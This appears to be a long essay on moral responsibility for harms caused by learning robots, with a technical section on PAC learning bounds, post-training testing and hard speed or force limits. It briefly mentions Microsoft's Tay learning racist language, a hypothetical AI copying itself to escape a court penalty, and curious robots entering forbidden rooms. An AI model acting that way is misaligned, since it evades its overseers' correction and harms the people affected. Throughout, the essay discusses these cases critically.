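Whether a robot's makers can answer for behaviour that nobody predicted depends on how broadly we describe the harm they should have foreseen. Anybody could foresee that a moving robot might run into someone, even though nobody foresaw that this one would gallop. If the broad description were always enough, no maker of anything that moves could plead ignorance, but requiring the narrow one would excuse them all. It seems better to ask whether someone who foresaw the harm under a given description would have known what to do about it. The broad description passes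 that test here, because an engineer could have set a speed limit without predicting the gallop, and the limit would have protected the child whatever gait the robot used.

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) gives two examples that help test this idea. In the first, a care home uses robots that help residents stand up and that adapt their pressure and speed to each person's preferences. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Nobody could have predicted that combination, but pulling a frail person too hard is one of the first dangers a designer of lifting robots would consider. A cap on force would guard against it whatever the cause, unless the force needed to lift one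 resident is enough to injure another.

In Porter's other example, a missile that uses machine learning finds and destroys a terrorist group's munitions factory in the mountains. Nobody on the ground dies, but debris contaminates a village's only source of clean water and endangers a hundred people. This is a more surprising kind of harm, because officers who had worried about civilians near the explosion would not have thought of protecting the water. But learning has little to do with it, since an ordinary missile that hit the same factory would have done the same damage.

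Open-ended learning could lead a robot to cause an unexpected kind of harm. For example, a kitchen robot that sets its own goals might discover that it can tidy away cables by unplugging them, and one night unplug the refrigerator where the grandmother keeps her insulin. Its makers had planned for collisions and knives, but none of their precautions would help here. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* allows that there may be a gap in responsibility when the consequences are unforeseeable, and this looks like such a case.

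The makers did know that the robot would acquire skills they could not list. Porter distinguishes decisions under risk, where people can put probabilities on the possible outcomes, from decisions under uncertainty, where they cannot. People who know they are deciding under uncertainty can take precautions that do not depend on predicting the harm. For example, they might have the robot demonstrate each new skill to the family before using it unsupervised. If the makers could easily have done this and did not, they bear some responsibility. The responsibility gap remains where every such precaution would have made a valuable robot useless.

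### Parents, pet owners and producers

Marino and Tamburrini argue that some kinds of responsibility do not require control. In their view, Matthias applied a condition for moral responsibility to every judgement that somebody should answer for a harm. People hold parents responsible for damage their children do, pet owners for damage their animals do, and factory owners for damage their workers do, even when it is hard to trace the damage to anything the parent or owner did. People also hold producers responsible because producers profit, following the maxim *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, which means that whoever takes the benefits should take the burdens.

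Some of these comparisons still depend on control. Marino and Tamburrini describe parents who have failed to give their children adequate education, care or supervision. These parents could have watched the child, so they had control earlier and neglected to use it. The same is true of a pet owner who leaves the gate open. By this reasoning, Sony would be responsible if it had never tested its robot around small obstacles, but not if it had done everything anyone could expect of it.

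If the robot is like a pet, its owners are responsible for the injury. In this case the owners are the injured child's parents, so they would owe compensation to their own son. The comparison makes more sense if the robot injures a neighbour's child. Even then, dog owners know roughly what dogs do because people have lived with dogs for thousands of years, while the owners of a robot that invents its own gaits have no such experience to rely on.

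The producer who profits is the only one in the list who can be responsible without having failed at anything. Sony would owe the family money simply because it sells robots for profit and one of them did damage, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. This seems fair, but a company can owe money without having done wrong. Marino and Tamburrini accept this and propose a shift from moral responsibility to another traditional kind, which mainly involves deciding what damage society can tolerate and how to distribute compensation.

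Their claim that there is no responsibility gap is therefore right about compensation. That is a fair point against Matthias, who did not separate moral from legal responsibility and thought traditional concepts were inadequate. But a family that has received compensation may still wonder whether somebody wronged their child, and the maxim about benefits and burdens does not answer that question. Porter has a related objection to strict moral liability, the idea that people can have a moral duty to make amends for a harm without being at fault. The objection is that this idea holds someone responsible without first establishing that the harm is hers to answer for.

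### Accepting responsibility in advance

If nobody is responsible under the ordinary rules, perhaps somebody could volunteer to take responsibility. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke discuss two proposals of this kind. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that someone in high office, such as a general, could accept "blank check" liability for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Taddeo and Blanchard describe a "moral gambit", in which people who deploy a machine knowing that something may go wrong take responsibility for the outcome.

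Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke regard the blank cheque as a form of scapegoating, because it selects people for their rank rather than for anything they did. They add that it cannot work for self-driving cars, whose users hold no high office. A toy company does have directors, though. Suppose a Sony director had announced before the launch that she would answer personally for any injury. After the accident, she would have to visit the family, explain what had happened, and see that the company paid them and changed the robot. If she refused, she would be to blame for breaking her word. But her promise would not make the injury her fault, just as promising to pay a friend's speeding fines does not make you guilty of speeding.

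Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish a gap in moral accountability from a gap in culpability. A promise like this closes the accountability gap, since the family now has someone who owes them an explanation. It may also prevent accidents, because a director who expects to face the families has a strong reason to ask her engineers about toddlers before the robot goes on sale.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would make the user responsible before the machine may act. In their view, nobody has a right to act freely in society without respecting the same right in others and being open to punishment for violating it. An autonomous machine can do neither, so it has no such right. A user who wants it to act on her behalf lends it her own right and must answer for how the machine uses it. They add that holding users responsible would indirectly push companies to make safer machines, presumably because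 buyers would refuse dangerous ones.

The injured child's parents would be the responsible users here. This theory holds that people forfeit rights when they fail to respect the rights of others, and parents who switch on a toy do not seem to have done that. If the robot's freedom to act derives from theirs, their excuses should also apply to what it does. A father who takes reasonable care but trips over a rug and falls on his son has not forfeited any rights. The effect on companies is also doubtful when the robot learns in use, because a family in a toy shop cannot tell which robot will later learn to gallop.

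### Porter's account of delegation

Porter gives the most detailed version of the idea that responsibility attaches to an earlier decision. She deliberately takes the hardest cases, in which people did not foresee the harm and were not negligent in failing to foresee it. When a harm comes from an honest design mistake, the machine's behaviour still reflects its makers' reasoning, faulty as it was. But when new behaviour emerges from interactions nobody expected, as with Tom's lifting robot, it does not reflect anyone's reasons, and people may be unable to step in before it does harm. Porter agrees with Matthias that people in such cases can lack both control and knowledge, but she denies that this leaves nobody responsible.

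Porter starts from Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's point about drunkenness, that an earlier choice can make someone responsible for what she does after losing control. Philosophers call this tracing. Porter extends it to people who act through others. Someone who delegates a task sets it in motion and authorises another to do it in her place. Setting something in motion is not enough to make a person responsible for the results. Someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious, because nobody on the pitch is acting in the organiser's place. But Porter argues that a person who has authorised a substitute is as answerable for the results as if she had acted herself.

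Several people delegate to the same machine. Engineers set its limits and confirm that it is ready, regulators approve it, and a user or manager hands over the task. In the care home, that would be the manager who decided to use the robots. Porter holds people in every group answerable, but only those who made the final decision. That excludes a computer scientist whose discovery somebody later used in the robot.

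Being answerable in this sense means that others may fairly demand a justification. Whether the person is also to blame depends on how good the justification is. Porter sets a strict standard. People must have avoided negligence, considered the ethics of the risk, such as whether those exposed to it would benefit, and had a purpose good enough to justify imposing it. If someone takes her new self-driving car to the supermarket just to enjoy the novelty, and it injures a child on the way, she is partly to blame. She might not be if she had chosen the car because it was safer.

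Porter is writing about machines that replace a person in some task, so the robot dog, which replaces a dog, does not fit this account neatly. But somebody at Sony used to choose how the robot walked, and a learning procedure now determines it. The engineers have delegated that choice, so they and whoever approved their work must answer for the gallop. Their purpose was to save battery power in a toy. By Porter's standard, this would hardly justify a risk to toddlers, and they would be to blame even if they had not been negligent.

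It may seem unfair to blame the engineers only because their robot met a child, when another company's engineers took the same risk and were lucky. Porter borrows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's answer that the unlucky engineers are no more blameworthy than the lucky ones, but are to blame for more things.

Treating people as if they had done the harm themselves faces a serious difficulty, because people are not responsible for everything they do. Porter borrows Elizabeth Anscombe's example of someone who unknowingly pumps poisoned water to a house, and admits that this person is not clearly responsible for the poisoning. If the pumper has an excuse, an engineer whose robot causes an equally surprising harm should have one too. Porter could reply that the pumper had no reason to think she was missing anything, whereas a person who delegates to a learning machine knows that she is giving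 up knowledge and control. That difference is real, but it lies in what the person knew when she delegated. Her responsibility therefore still depends on foresight, and delegation itself adds less than Porter suggests.

Porter's account also leaves nobody to blame for some harms, including Tom's injuries if people built the lifting robot carefully, assessed its risks fairly, and bought it to help residents and spare the staff exhausting work. "Gaps in blame do not entail gaps in responsibility," Porter writes, because the engineers, the regulators and the manager still owe Tom a justification. Matthias defined a responsible person in two ways, as someone who can explain her conduct and as a proper target of reactions such as resentment. Porter has found people who meet the first definition, but anyone who cares about the second will think that a gap in blame is still a gap in responsibility.

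In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that this disagreement is much older than learning machines. Philosophers have long disputed how much resentment and similar reactions should matter in a theory of responsibility, and more facts about the lifting robot would not settle that dispute.

### Users who teach and institutions that approve

People who live with a learning robot also help to train it. Similarly, internet users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay racist language. Those who did so deliberately are obvious people to blame for what it then wrote, and so is Microsoft, which let strangers teach it.

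Tom was also teaching his lifting robot, since it adapted to his preferences. But he may not have realised that he was teaching it, and he could not have known how it would respond to an unusual gesture and a lawnmower. It would be absurd to blame him for his own injury. The parents of the injured child could fall somewhere in between. If the robot dog had learned to gallop because the family clapped whenever it ran, they would have encouraged the running and seen the result every evening, much like people who teach a puppy to jump up at visitors. In Matthias's version, the dog galloped to save its battery, and the family had not taught it to.

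A user's responsibility for what she teaches a robot seems to depend on whether she knows she is teaching it and can see what it has learned. The designer largely determines both. A robot could show its owner a new gait and ask whether to keep it, and an owner who said yes would have accepted a share of the responsibility. If the robot gives no sign that it is learning from its owner, the responsibility stays with the people who built it that way.

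Hybrid theories take this sharing much further. Gunkel describes F. Allan Hanson's "extended agency theory", on which moral agency belongs jointly to people and their artefacts. Gunkel worries that somebody still has to decide who in the network answers for what, and that its members can exploit the arrangement. Low-ranking defendants at Nuremberg blamed their superiors. After the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, senior officials blamed a "few bad apples" in the lower ranks. After the financial crisis of 2008, nobody could identify who was responsible for the collapse because the trade in mortgage securities was so complicated.

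Responsibility does not have to disappear when many people share it. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly two hundred people died. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody had checked the doors, and the designers had fitted no lights to warn the captain. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* cites this as a case in which many people were responsible and the difficulty was working out how responsible each of them was.

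On the ferry, however, each of these people had done something wrong. If everyone involved with the robot dog behaved reasonably, there is no blame to share, no matter how many people we include. This is probably the best answer a defender of the gap can give to hybrid theories.

An institution can fail even when each of its members behaves reasonably. Suppose the engineers working on a robot's gait assumed that the safety team had tested the robot near children, and the safety team assumed that the gait would not change after the tests. Given what each team had been told, neither assumption was careless, but the company should have made it somebody's job to check. Philosophers disagree about whether the company itself can be morally responsible for such a failure. Porter thinks that only its members can, because a company understands nothing beyond what the people in it understand. She adds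 that victims who heard that a corporation was responsible would still ask who had made the decisions, and why. In this example, the answer might be whoever divided the work between the two teams.

### The robot itself

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a machine can be a moral agent without a mind or free will. It has to interact with its surroundings, act without prompting, adapt its rules of behaviour, and be able to do moral good or harm. They called such a machine accountable for what it does, and reserved "responsible" for agents with mental states such as intentions. If a machine behaves badly, people can modify, disconnect or delete it.

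A robot dog that invents its own gait seems to qualify as accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense. But the family would also want a dangerous lawnmower modified or disconnected, and doing that would not settle whether anyone should have prevented the accident. Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability from responsibility, so calling a robot accountable in their sense leaves open who, if anyone, is to blame.

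Deborah Johnson rejects even this much moral agency for machines. In her account, which Gunkel quotes, she accepts that a computer system has a kind of intentionality that works alongside the intentions of its designer and user. But she does not think this makes the system an independent moral agent, since people still produce it. She and Keith Miller add that it is dangerous to think of computers as autonomous moral agents. This is the same worry about scapegoats, because a company that could blame the robot dog would have less reason to find out who had left its speed unlimited.

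*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects blaming present-day robots for much the same reason as Sparrow, that blame cannot affect them, but allows that this could change. It describes a scientist who replaces a person's nerve cells one by one with microchips that do the same work, and asks whether it would still be nonsense to suppose that a robot could feel pain. Feeling pain would not be enough to make a robot responsible, since dogs feel pain and we do not hold them morally responsible for knocking over a vase. Porter thinks that machines that had learned to act for the sake of others might one day bear a small share of responsibility alongside the people who delegated to them.

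Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, ask when it would be useful to be able to penalise machines, leaving aside what machines deserve. They take maritime law as their model. It lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then caused harm, a court could take its money or cancel its registration. They doubt that requiring every system to have a human owner would be enough, since owners die, hide, or plead that they could not foresee what the system would do.

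Leibo and colleagues worry that a program facing a penalty could copy itself and return under a new name. A court could at least impound a robot dog, but this would achieve little when the manufacturer can be identified and the robot's resale value is less than the hospital bill. Leibo and colleagues also suggest giving machines a fund to pay for damage, like the *peculium* that Roman slave owners set aside for a slave's business dealings. The *peculium* limited what the owner owed, and a modern fund that did the same would protect Sony at the family's expense.

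### Gaps worth having

The replies so far rest on the assumption that a responsibility gap would be a bad thing. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are welcome because many moral choices are tragic, meaning that a person has conflicting obligations and will leave one of them unmet whatever she does. A doctor who can save only one of two dying patients faces such a choice. Danaher draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who compared such conflicts to conflicts between desires. People drop a belief when they discover it is false, but a desire they did not act on can persist as regret. Someone who wanted to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and chose Aruba, may go on regretting New York. The doctor's obligation to the patient she did not save stays with her in a similar way.

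Danaher describes three ways of coping. One is for people to persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, which means hiding from the truth. Another is to take responsibility for it, which may bring guilt and blame from others who would have chosen differently but no better. Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Danaher cites Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which the user of an automated car takes the blame for a system she had no say in designing. The parents who switched on the robot dog could easily be blamed in the same way.

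People can also delegate the choice. Delegating it to another person moves the burden to them. Facebook's content moderators, for instance, look at traumatic material so that other users do not have to. A machine would not suffer from making the choice, so Danaher thinks delegating to one can be less harmful. But we lose this benefit if we then look for a person to blame. He claims only that delegating to machines is sometimes worthwhile, and he warns that some machines would make the burden heavier.

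Danaher's argument gives no reason to welcome a responsibility gap in the case of the robot dog, because nobody at Sony had to choose between a child's safety and another obligation of similar weight. They could have limited the robot's speed and accepted a flatter battery. The argument applies better to a system that allocates ventilators in a pandemic. Tossing a coin would also spare the doctors the choice, as Danaher notes, but a machine can take account of the patients' chances of survival. Somebody then has to decide how much those chances should count against, say, the patients' ages, and that person faces the doctor's dilemma for every patient at once. Danaher recognises a problem of this sort and calls it a "meta-tragedy" in the design of autonomous machines.

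A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, had previously argued for closing accountability gaps in autonomous weapons and was delighted to have that assumption questioned. But Bryson, whom Danaher cites, fears that people will use autonomous machines to escape their obligations to others. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke criticise writers who play down the gap, arguing that even if some of the problems are exaggerated, that is no excuse for ignoring them. A hospital could partly address these concerns by letting a machine choose between patients while making a doctor responsible for explaining to the families how it chooses. Somebody would then still have to answer for using the machine, even though nobody would be to blame for its choice.

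*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives a different argument that a responsibility gap need not be a disaster. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent the same harm from happening again, and a programmer can often do that by repairing the machine, without anyone being punished. Another is to affirm the worth of the victim. If an autonomous weapon kills a soldier and nobody is responsible, the chapter suggests, a funeral can still affirm his worth. Repairs do prevent accidents if somebody has a duty to make them. The funeral is a weaker substitute, because it would be much the same if the soldier had died of a fever. His family would want to know whether he died because somebody sent out a weapon that should have stayed in storage.

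## What learning theory can promise about a robot's future behaviour

Computational learning theory, a branch of computer science, studies how well a machine can judge new cases after a given number of examples, which makes it relevant to Matthias's premise about prediction. Before a robot has learned anything, the theory's theorems can sometimes be used to set an upper limit on its error rate, but not to predict its next movement.

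### How many examples are enough

Suppose a kitchen robot has to learn which objects it may pick up. It can check twenty features, such as whether an object is cool, dry, closed or unbreakable. The family's rule is that the robot may pick up an object only if it has every feature on a certain list, but the robot does not know the list. Each feature is either on the list or not, so there are 2^20 possible rules, or about a million. The family shows the robot one object after another and tells it which ones it may pick up.

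The robot can learn by starting with a list of all twenty features and crossing off any that are missing from an object the family approves.

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant devised a framework for working out how many examples such a learner needs, called probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning. Whoever uses it has to choose two numbers. One, written ε, is the share of future objects that the robot may misjudge. The other, written δ, is the acceptable chance of ending up with a worse rule than that because the examples happened to be unrepresentative. The "approximately" in the name refers to ε and the "probably" to δ. If H is the set of possible rules and |H| is how many there are, it is enough to have m examples, where

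m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

and ln is the natural logarithm. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) gives the bound in this form.

In the proof, a rule is bad if it misjudges more than a share ε of objects. The chance that a bad rule agrees with the family about one random object is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it agrees about m independent objects is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with every example is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound. The robot always keeps a rule that agrees with every example, so its rule is good unless a bad rule also agrees with every example.

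If the family will accept errors on 1 per cent of objects and a 5 per cent chance of a worse result, then ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The logarithm of 2^20 is about 13.86 and the logarithm of 20 is about 3.00. Their sum, divided by ε, gives about 1,686 examples. Providing that many would be tedious for a family but easy for a manufacturer. Doubling the number of possible rules would add only 69 examples, and reducing δ to 0.1 per cent would add 391. Halving ε would have a larger effect, because it would double the total.

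This is a prediction about what a robot will do after it has learned, and it can be made without knowing which rule the robot will learn. If Matthias meant that no one can say anything reliable about such machines "in principle", he was wrong about at least some of them.

### What the figure of 1,686 depends on

Marino and Tamburrini asked in 2006 whether a manufacturer could use PAC learning to certify a robot. They thought that in many relevant cases the manufacturer could not, partly because nobody can check the assumptions. The bound assumes that one of the million rules is exactly right and that no example is ever labelled wrongly. For a robot that has to learn to recognise tigers from pictures, Marino and Tamburrini asked what the correct rule would be, and how anyone could tell whether the robot's set of rules contains something close to it.

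Learning theorists can drop both assumptions if they have more data. The robot then looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples, and the theory limits how far the robot's performance on new objects can fall short of the best available rule. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* gives a bound for this case that has ε² where the earlier bound has ε. With the same numbers, it requires about 351,000 examples. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, attributes the difference to variance. A rule that is almost never wrong gives nearly the same result on every sample, so measuring its error rate takes less data.

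The number of possible rules is a bigger obstacle. A neural network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2^32,000,000 different forms, and the first bound would then require about 2.2 billion examples. When the number of rules is infinite, theorists instead use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can sort in every possible way. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) reports that a finite number of examples is enough if and only if this dimension is finite. Networks often learn well from far fewer examples than such bounds require, but an engineer who counts on this is relying on experience with other networks rather than on the theorem.

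The bound assumes that the objects the robot meets later come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the ones it learned from. If they don't, more data from the original source does not help. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes PAC learning as philosophically interesting because it identifies many cases where induction works, at least probably and approximately, despite David Hume's doubts about whether the past is any guide to the future. But Marino and Tamburrini argue that believing one's data are representative is as hard to justify as any other inductive conclusion. They seem to be right, because the theorem assumes that the future will resemble the sample and so cannot be evidence that it will.

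Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008) argue in *Learning robots interacting with humans* that a robot can learn from experience only with the help of background hypotheses, including hypotheses about its surroundings. Because these hypotheses are conjectures, they limit how well people can predict and control the robot. The argument covers reinforcement learning too, since a robot that learns by trial and error also depends on assumptions about its environment.

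Some of these conjectures are fairly safe in a kitchen. A manufacturer that collected its examples in five hundred ordinary homes has good reason to expect cups and pans in the next one. But a robot that learns in use changes what it encounters. Once it has taught itself to open drawers, it comes across knives, which may not have been in any of the examples.

### Which errors, and how bad

Even when all the assumptions hold, the bound limits only how often the robot is wrong. Marino and Tamburrini point out that PAC learning does not ensure that the rare errors will not be disastrous. If the kitchen robot handles two hundred objects a day and misjudges 1 per cent of them, it makes two mistakes daily, which could be as harmless as leaving a clean cup on the table or as dangerous as picking up a pan of hot oil.

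Crossing features off rules out the second kind of mistake. The robot never crosses off a feature that is really on the family's list, because every object the family approves has that feature. Its list may be too long, so it may leave alone some objects that it could have picked up, but it will not pick up one that it shouldn't. A robot that instead looked for the shortest list that agrees with all the examples could easily leave out "cool". Both robots satisfy the bound with the same 1,686 examples, but only the second is dangerous. An engineer who chose the method would know which kind of mistake to expect, which the error rate alone does not show.

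Engineers can also count only the errors that matter. They might ignore the cups and require that the robot wrongly pick up something dangerous no more than once in a million objects. The bound then rises to nearly 17 million examples, so the objection about disastrous errors becomes an objection about how many examples are needed. The objection remains, because someone still has to decide in advance which errors count as dangerous.

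The 5 per cent is the chance that a robot's examples were so unlucky that it learned a worse rule than promised. If a company sells robots to a thousand families and each family trains its own on 1,686 objects, the theorem allows for about fifty robots that misjudge more than 1 per cent of objects, and the company cannot tell from the theorem which ones they are.

### Whether some simple rules are impossible to learn

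Marino and Tamburrini's more striking argument for the limits of prediction is that some rules with a simple logical form, such as the disjunction of two conjunctions, are provably not PAC-learnable. In the kitchen, this might be the rule that the robot may pick up an object that is either cool and dry or plastic and empty. If no machine could learn even this, there would be little hope of one learning the rules of a household.

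The claim holds only under a condition that Marino and Tamburrini leave out. They cite a 1988 paper by Leonard Pitt and Valiant. *The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes* (Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues, 2007) describes that paper's result as one about proper learning, in which the learner must state its answer in the same form as the rule it is trying to learn. A robot that must answer with two conjunctions joined by "or" cannot learn rules of that form efficiently unless NP = RP. Few computer scientists believe that NP = RP, which would mean that computers making random choices can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

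A robot can learn these rules if it may state its answer in another form. In the lecture notes *Proper vs Improper Learning*, Chan (2019) uses the fact that an "or" of "ands" can always be rewritten as an "and" of "ors". The kitchen rule becomes (cool or plastic) and (cool or empty) and (dry or plastic) and (dry or empty). The robot can treat each pair as a single feature and cross off pairs as it crossed off features before. Twenty features give 190 pairs, or 210 items counting the original features, so there are 2^210 possible rules. With the same ε and δ as before, the bound is about 14,900 examples. A robot restricted to the original form would have a bound of about 3,100, but with many features it might take impossibly long to find a rule that fits the examples.

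Part of the confusion is about what "learnable" means. Marino and Tamburrini's definition includes a limit on computing time. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses a definition with no such limit, under which every finite set of rules is learnable, including Marino and Tamburrini's.

The family has no reason to care what form the robot stores its rule in, so this example gives little support to the view that learning robots are unpredictable. Marino and Tamburrini could have chosen a better one, since Alekhnovich and colleagues also describe results that hold whatever form the learned rule takes. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed that if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as people think, no efficient method can learn every rule in a set rich enough to include functions that look random. These results show that some regularities are beyond any practical learner.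 It is less clear that a household contains any, because cryptographers design such functions to be hard to learn, while most people who tell a robot which cups to pick up want it to understand them.

### What three thousand clean trials show

A manufacturer can avoid many of these difficulties by testing the robot after it has finished learning. Suppose Sony's engineers send a robot dog past a toddler-sized dummy 3,000 times and it never hits the dummy. If its true collision rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. The engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the collision rate is at most 1 in 1,000. If they tested many robots with higher collision rates, they would wrongly pass no more than about one in twenty.

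The calculation is the PAC bound for a set containing only one rule. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives 2,996 trials. The number no longer depends on the size of the network, because the engineers are checking only the policy that training produced, not every policy it might have produced.

Marino and Tamburrini warn that a machine may do well in a test and still do badly later, because it can fit the test examples too closely as well as the training examples. They quote a textbook report that fitting noisy data too closely made one learning method 10 to 25 per cent less accurate on most of the tasks in a study. The danger is familiar for training examples, but a machine fits the test examples too closely mainly when engineers use the same test to choose between versions. If they try a hundred policies and sell whichever one passes, a bad policy is more likely to pass by luck. They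 can correct for this by giving each policy about 7,600 trials, or by testing the chosen policy again on new ones.

The trials must also resemble the robot's later use. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) state a similar condition for software in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*. Random tests support conclusions about reliability if testers have an accurate picture of how people will use the program. For a home robot, trials with a stationary dummy are poor evidence of how it will behave around a toddler who is chasing a dog.

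Walkinshaw and colleagues use PAC learning to decide when to stop testing. They treat the parts of a program that a test executes as a list of yes-or-no features, and calculate how many random tests to run before more are unlikely to execute any new parts. They checked this calculation on 7,198 units of Java code and on an autonomous driver in a simulator. The method would be less informative for a learned policy, because a neural network runs much the same lines of code whatever its input. Testers could execute all of those lines without discovering how the robot responds to a child.

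A clean record is evidence only about the policy that the engineers tested. If the robot dog walked in all 3,000 trials and then learns to gallop, they have no trials of the gallop. They could freeze each new policy and repeat the test, but at a minute per trial that takes fifty hours. If the dog changes its gait every evening, they could not finish testing one gait before it learned the next. Engineers can run the trials faster in a simulator, but then they need evidence that the simulator is accurate.

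A company can also test how a robot learns. It could let 3,000 robot dogs learn for a year in 3,000 homes and count how many injure someone. If none does, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 dogs will injure someone in their first year, provided that later customers have similar homes. This answers Matthias, because the claim holds for robots whose policies keep changing in ways nobody has predicted. However, the trial is expensive and exposes the first 3,000 families to the risk of injury.

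A collision rate that seems low for one robot can mean many collisions across a large number of them. Suppose 10,000 families own the robot dog, and each dog passes a child ten times a day. At a rate of 1 collision in 1,000 passes, the 100,000 daily passes would result in a hundred collisions. To support a claim of no more than one collision a day, the engineers would need about 300,000 trials without a collision, which would take nearly seven months at a minute each, day and night.

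If all 10,000 dogs have the same fixed policy, the company can at least learn quickly from experience, because its customers' dogs together complete 3,000 passes in under an hour. If each dog learns by itself, there are 10,000 different policies, with only ten passes a day as evidence about each. A single dog would take 300 days to complete 3,000 passes, and its policy would have changed by then.

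### Robots that choose what to learn

So far somebody has decided what the robot should learn. In open-ended learning the robot finds its own goals, so it is harder even to state what a guarantee would be about. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, try to do so mathematically. They imagine that the robot first explores by itself and that a user then gives it tasks, drawn at random from all the tasks a user might choose in that environment. The robot explores well if it then performs well on average. In symbols, it should find

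θ* = argmax_θ E_{g∼τ} [ E_π R(g) ]

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the robot's controller, g is a goal from the distribution τ of all possible goals, π is the policy the robot follows in pursuit of that goal, and R(g) is its score. E means an average.

This objective measures what the robot can do when it has finished exploring, and places no limit on what it does in the meantime. A robot that breaks forty glasses while learning to stack them could still get a perfect score. Averaging also obscures failures, as it did with Matthias's elevators. The distribution of all possible goals is manageable in a laboratory with a few objects but has no clear boundary in a home. Baldassarre and colleagues note that a robot guided only by its own curiosity may learn useless things, search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room.

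Baldassarre and colleagues' remedy is to give the robot purposes. A purpose is what a designer or user wants, described without reference to any particular place, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. The robot needs its own internal version of the purpose, which they call a need if a designer builds it in and a mission if the robot acquires it from a user. In one kitchen the fruit-sorting mission might lead to bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another to apples in a pot. Human and robot are aligned when the same states of the world satisfy both the person's purpose and the robot's version of it.

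Baldassarre and colleagues divide this task into four sub-problems. The robot has to acquire missions that match what people want, which is difficult when people use ambiguous language or give only a few examples. It has to work out what a mission means in the room it is in, for instance by recognising which objects are fruit. It has to become competent at achieving the result. Finally, it has to arbitrate between conflicting purposes.

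They illustrate arbitration with an imagined robot that has a built-in need to keep its battery charged, with a priority of 2, and a mission to be near a smiling person during the day, which the user has given a priority of 10. The robot visits the person so often that it risks running out of power, and at night it disturbs someone who is asleep. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and adds a penalty for approaching people at night, and the robot behaves well. Correcting a robot after it makes mistakes is sensible when the mistakes are harmless, but it would be a bad way to discover that a robot dog gives too little weight to toddlers' safety, because a child could be hurt first.

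How a robot chooses between purposes matters more for safety than the exact priority numbers. Baldassarre and colleagues describe one method in which the robot chooses at random, with higher-priority purposes more likely to be chosen. Suppose avoiding people has a priority of 5, tidying has a priority of 2, and both are equally useful at the moment. By their formula, with its adjustable parameter set to 1, the robot would put tidying first about one time in twenty. Adding the purposes together as a weighted sum has a similar weakness, because enough tidying can outweigh some danger. They also describe a strict hierarchy, in which the robot must satisfy safety purposes before it considers any others. Of the three methods, this is the only one a manufacturer could explain to a concerned parent without mentioning odds.

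They give two conditions for alignment, depending on what the user wants. If any state that fulfils the purpose will do, the robot must be able to reach at least one reliably. A family that wants the fruit sorted, for example, does not mind which container holds the apples. If the user will choose the details later, the robot must be able to reach every such state reliably, or as many as possible. For this second case, they propose that the robot maximise its average competence over all these states. That is weaker than the condition, since a robot could average 95 per cent while always failing at one state in twenty.

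Both conditions concern the states the robot reaches and how reliably it reaches them, not what it does on the way. A robot can put every apple in the right pot and still knock over a child between the table and the shelf. Designers can add purposes with negative value, such as not hurting people, and Baldassarre and colleagues regard these as critical for safety. But the robot then has to recognise when it is about to hurt someone, which again raises the problem of matching its version of a purpose to ours. Their paper is theoretical, and describes precisely what engineers would have to guarantee without providing a way to guarantee it.

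### A limit that learning cannot change

Some guarantees do not depend on what the robot has learned. Suppose Sony puts a small program between the robot dog's policy and its motors. Whenever the policy outputs a command for a speed above half a metre per second, the program replaces it with a command for half a metre per second. It passes on every other command unchanged. No command above the limit ever reaches the motors, whatever the policy does. The proof takes one line and needs no examples or assumptions about the policy, so the guarantee still holds if the policy changes every evening.

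The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so slowing a robot dog from two metres per second to half a metre per second cuts the energy with which it would hit a child to a sixteenth.

Engineers can similarly limit an arm's force by limiting the turning force of each motor. The limit has to allow for the arm's position, because a joint limited to 20 newton-metres can push with 40 newtons at a point half a metre away, but with 80 newtons at a quarter of a metre. A moving arm can also hit harder than it can push, so engineers need to limit its speed as well.

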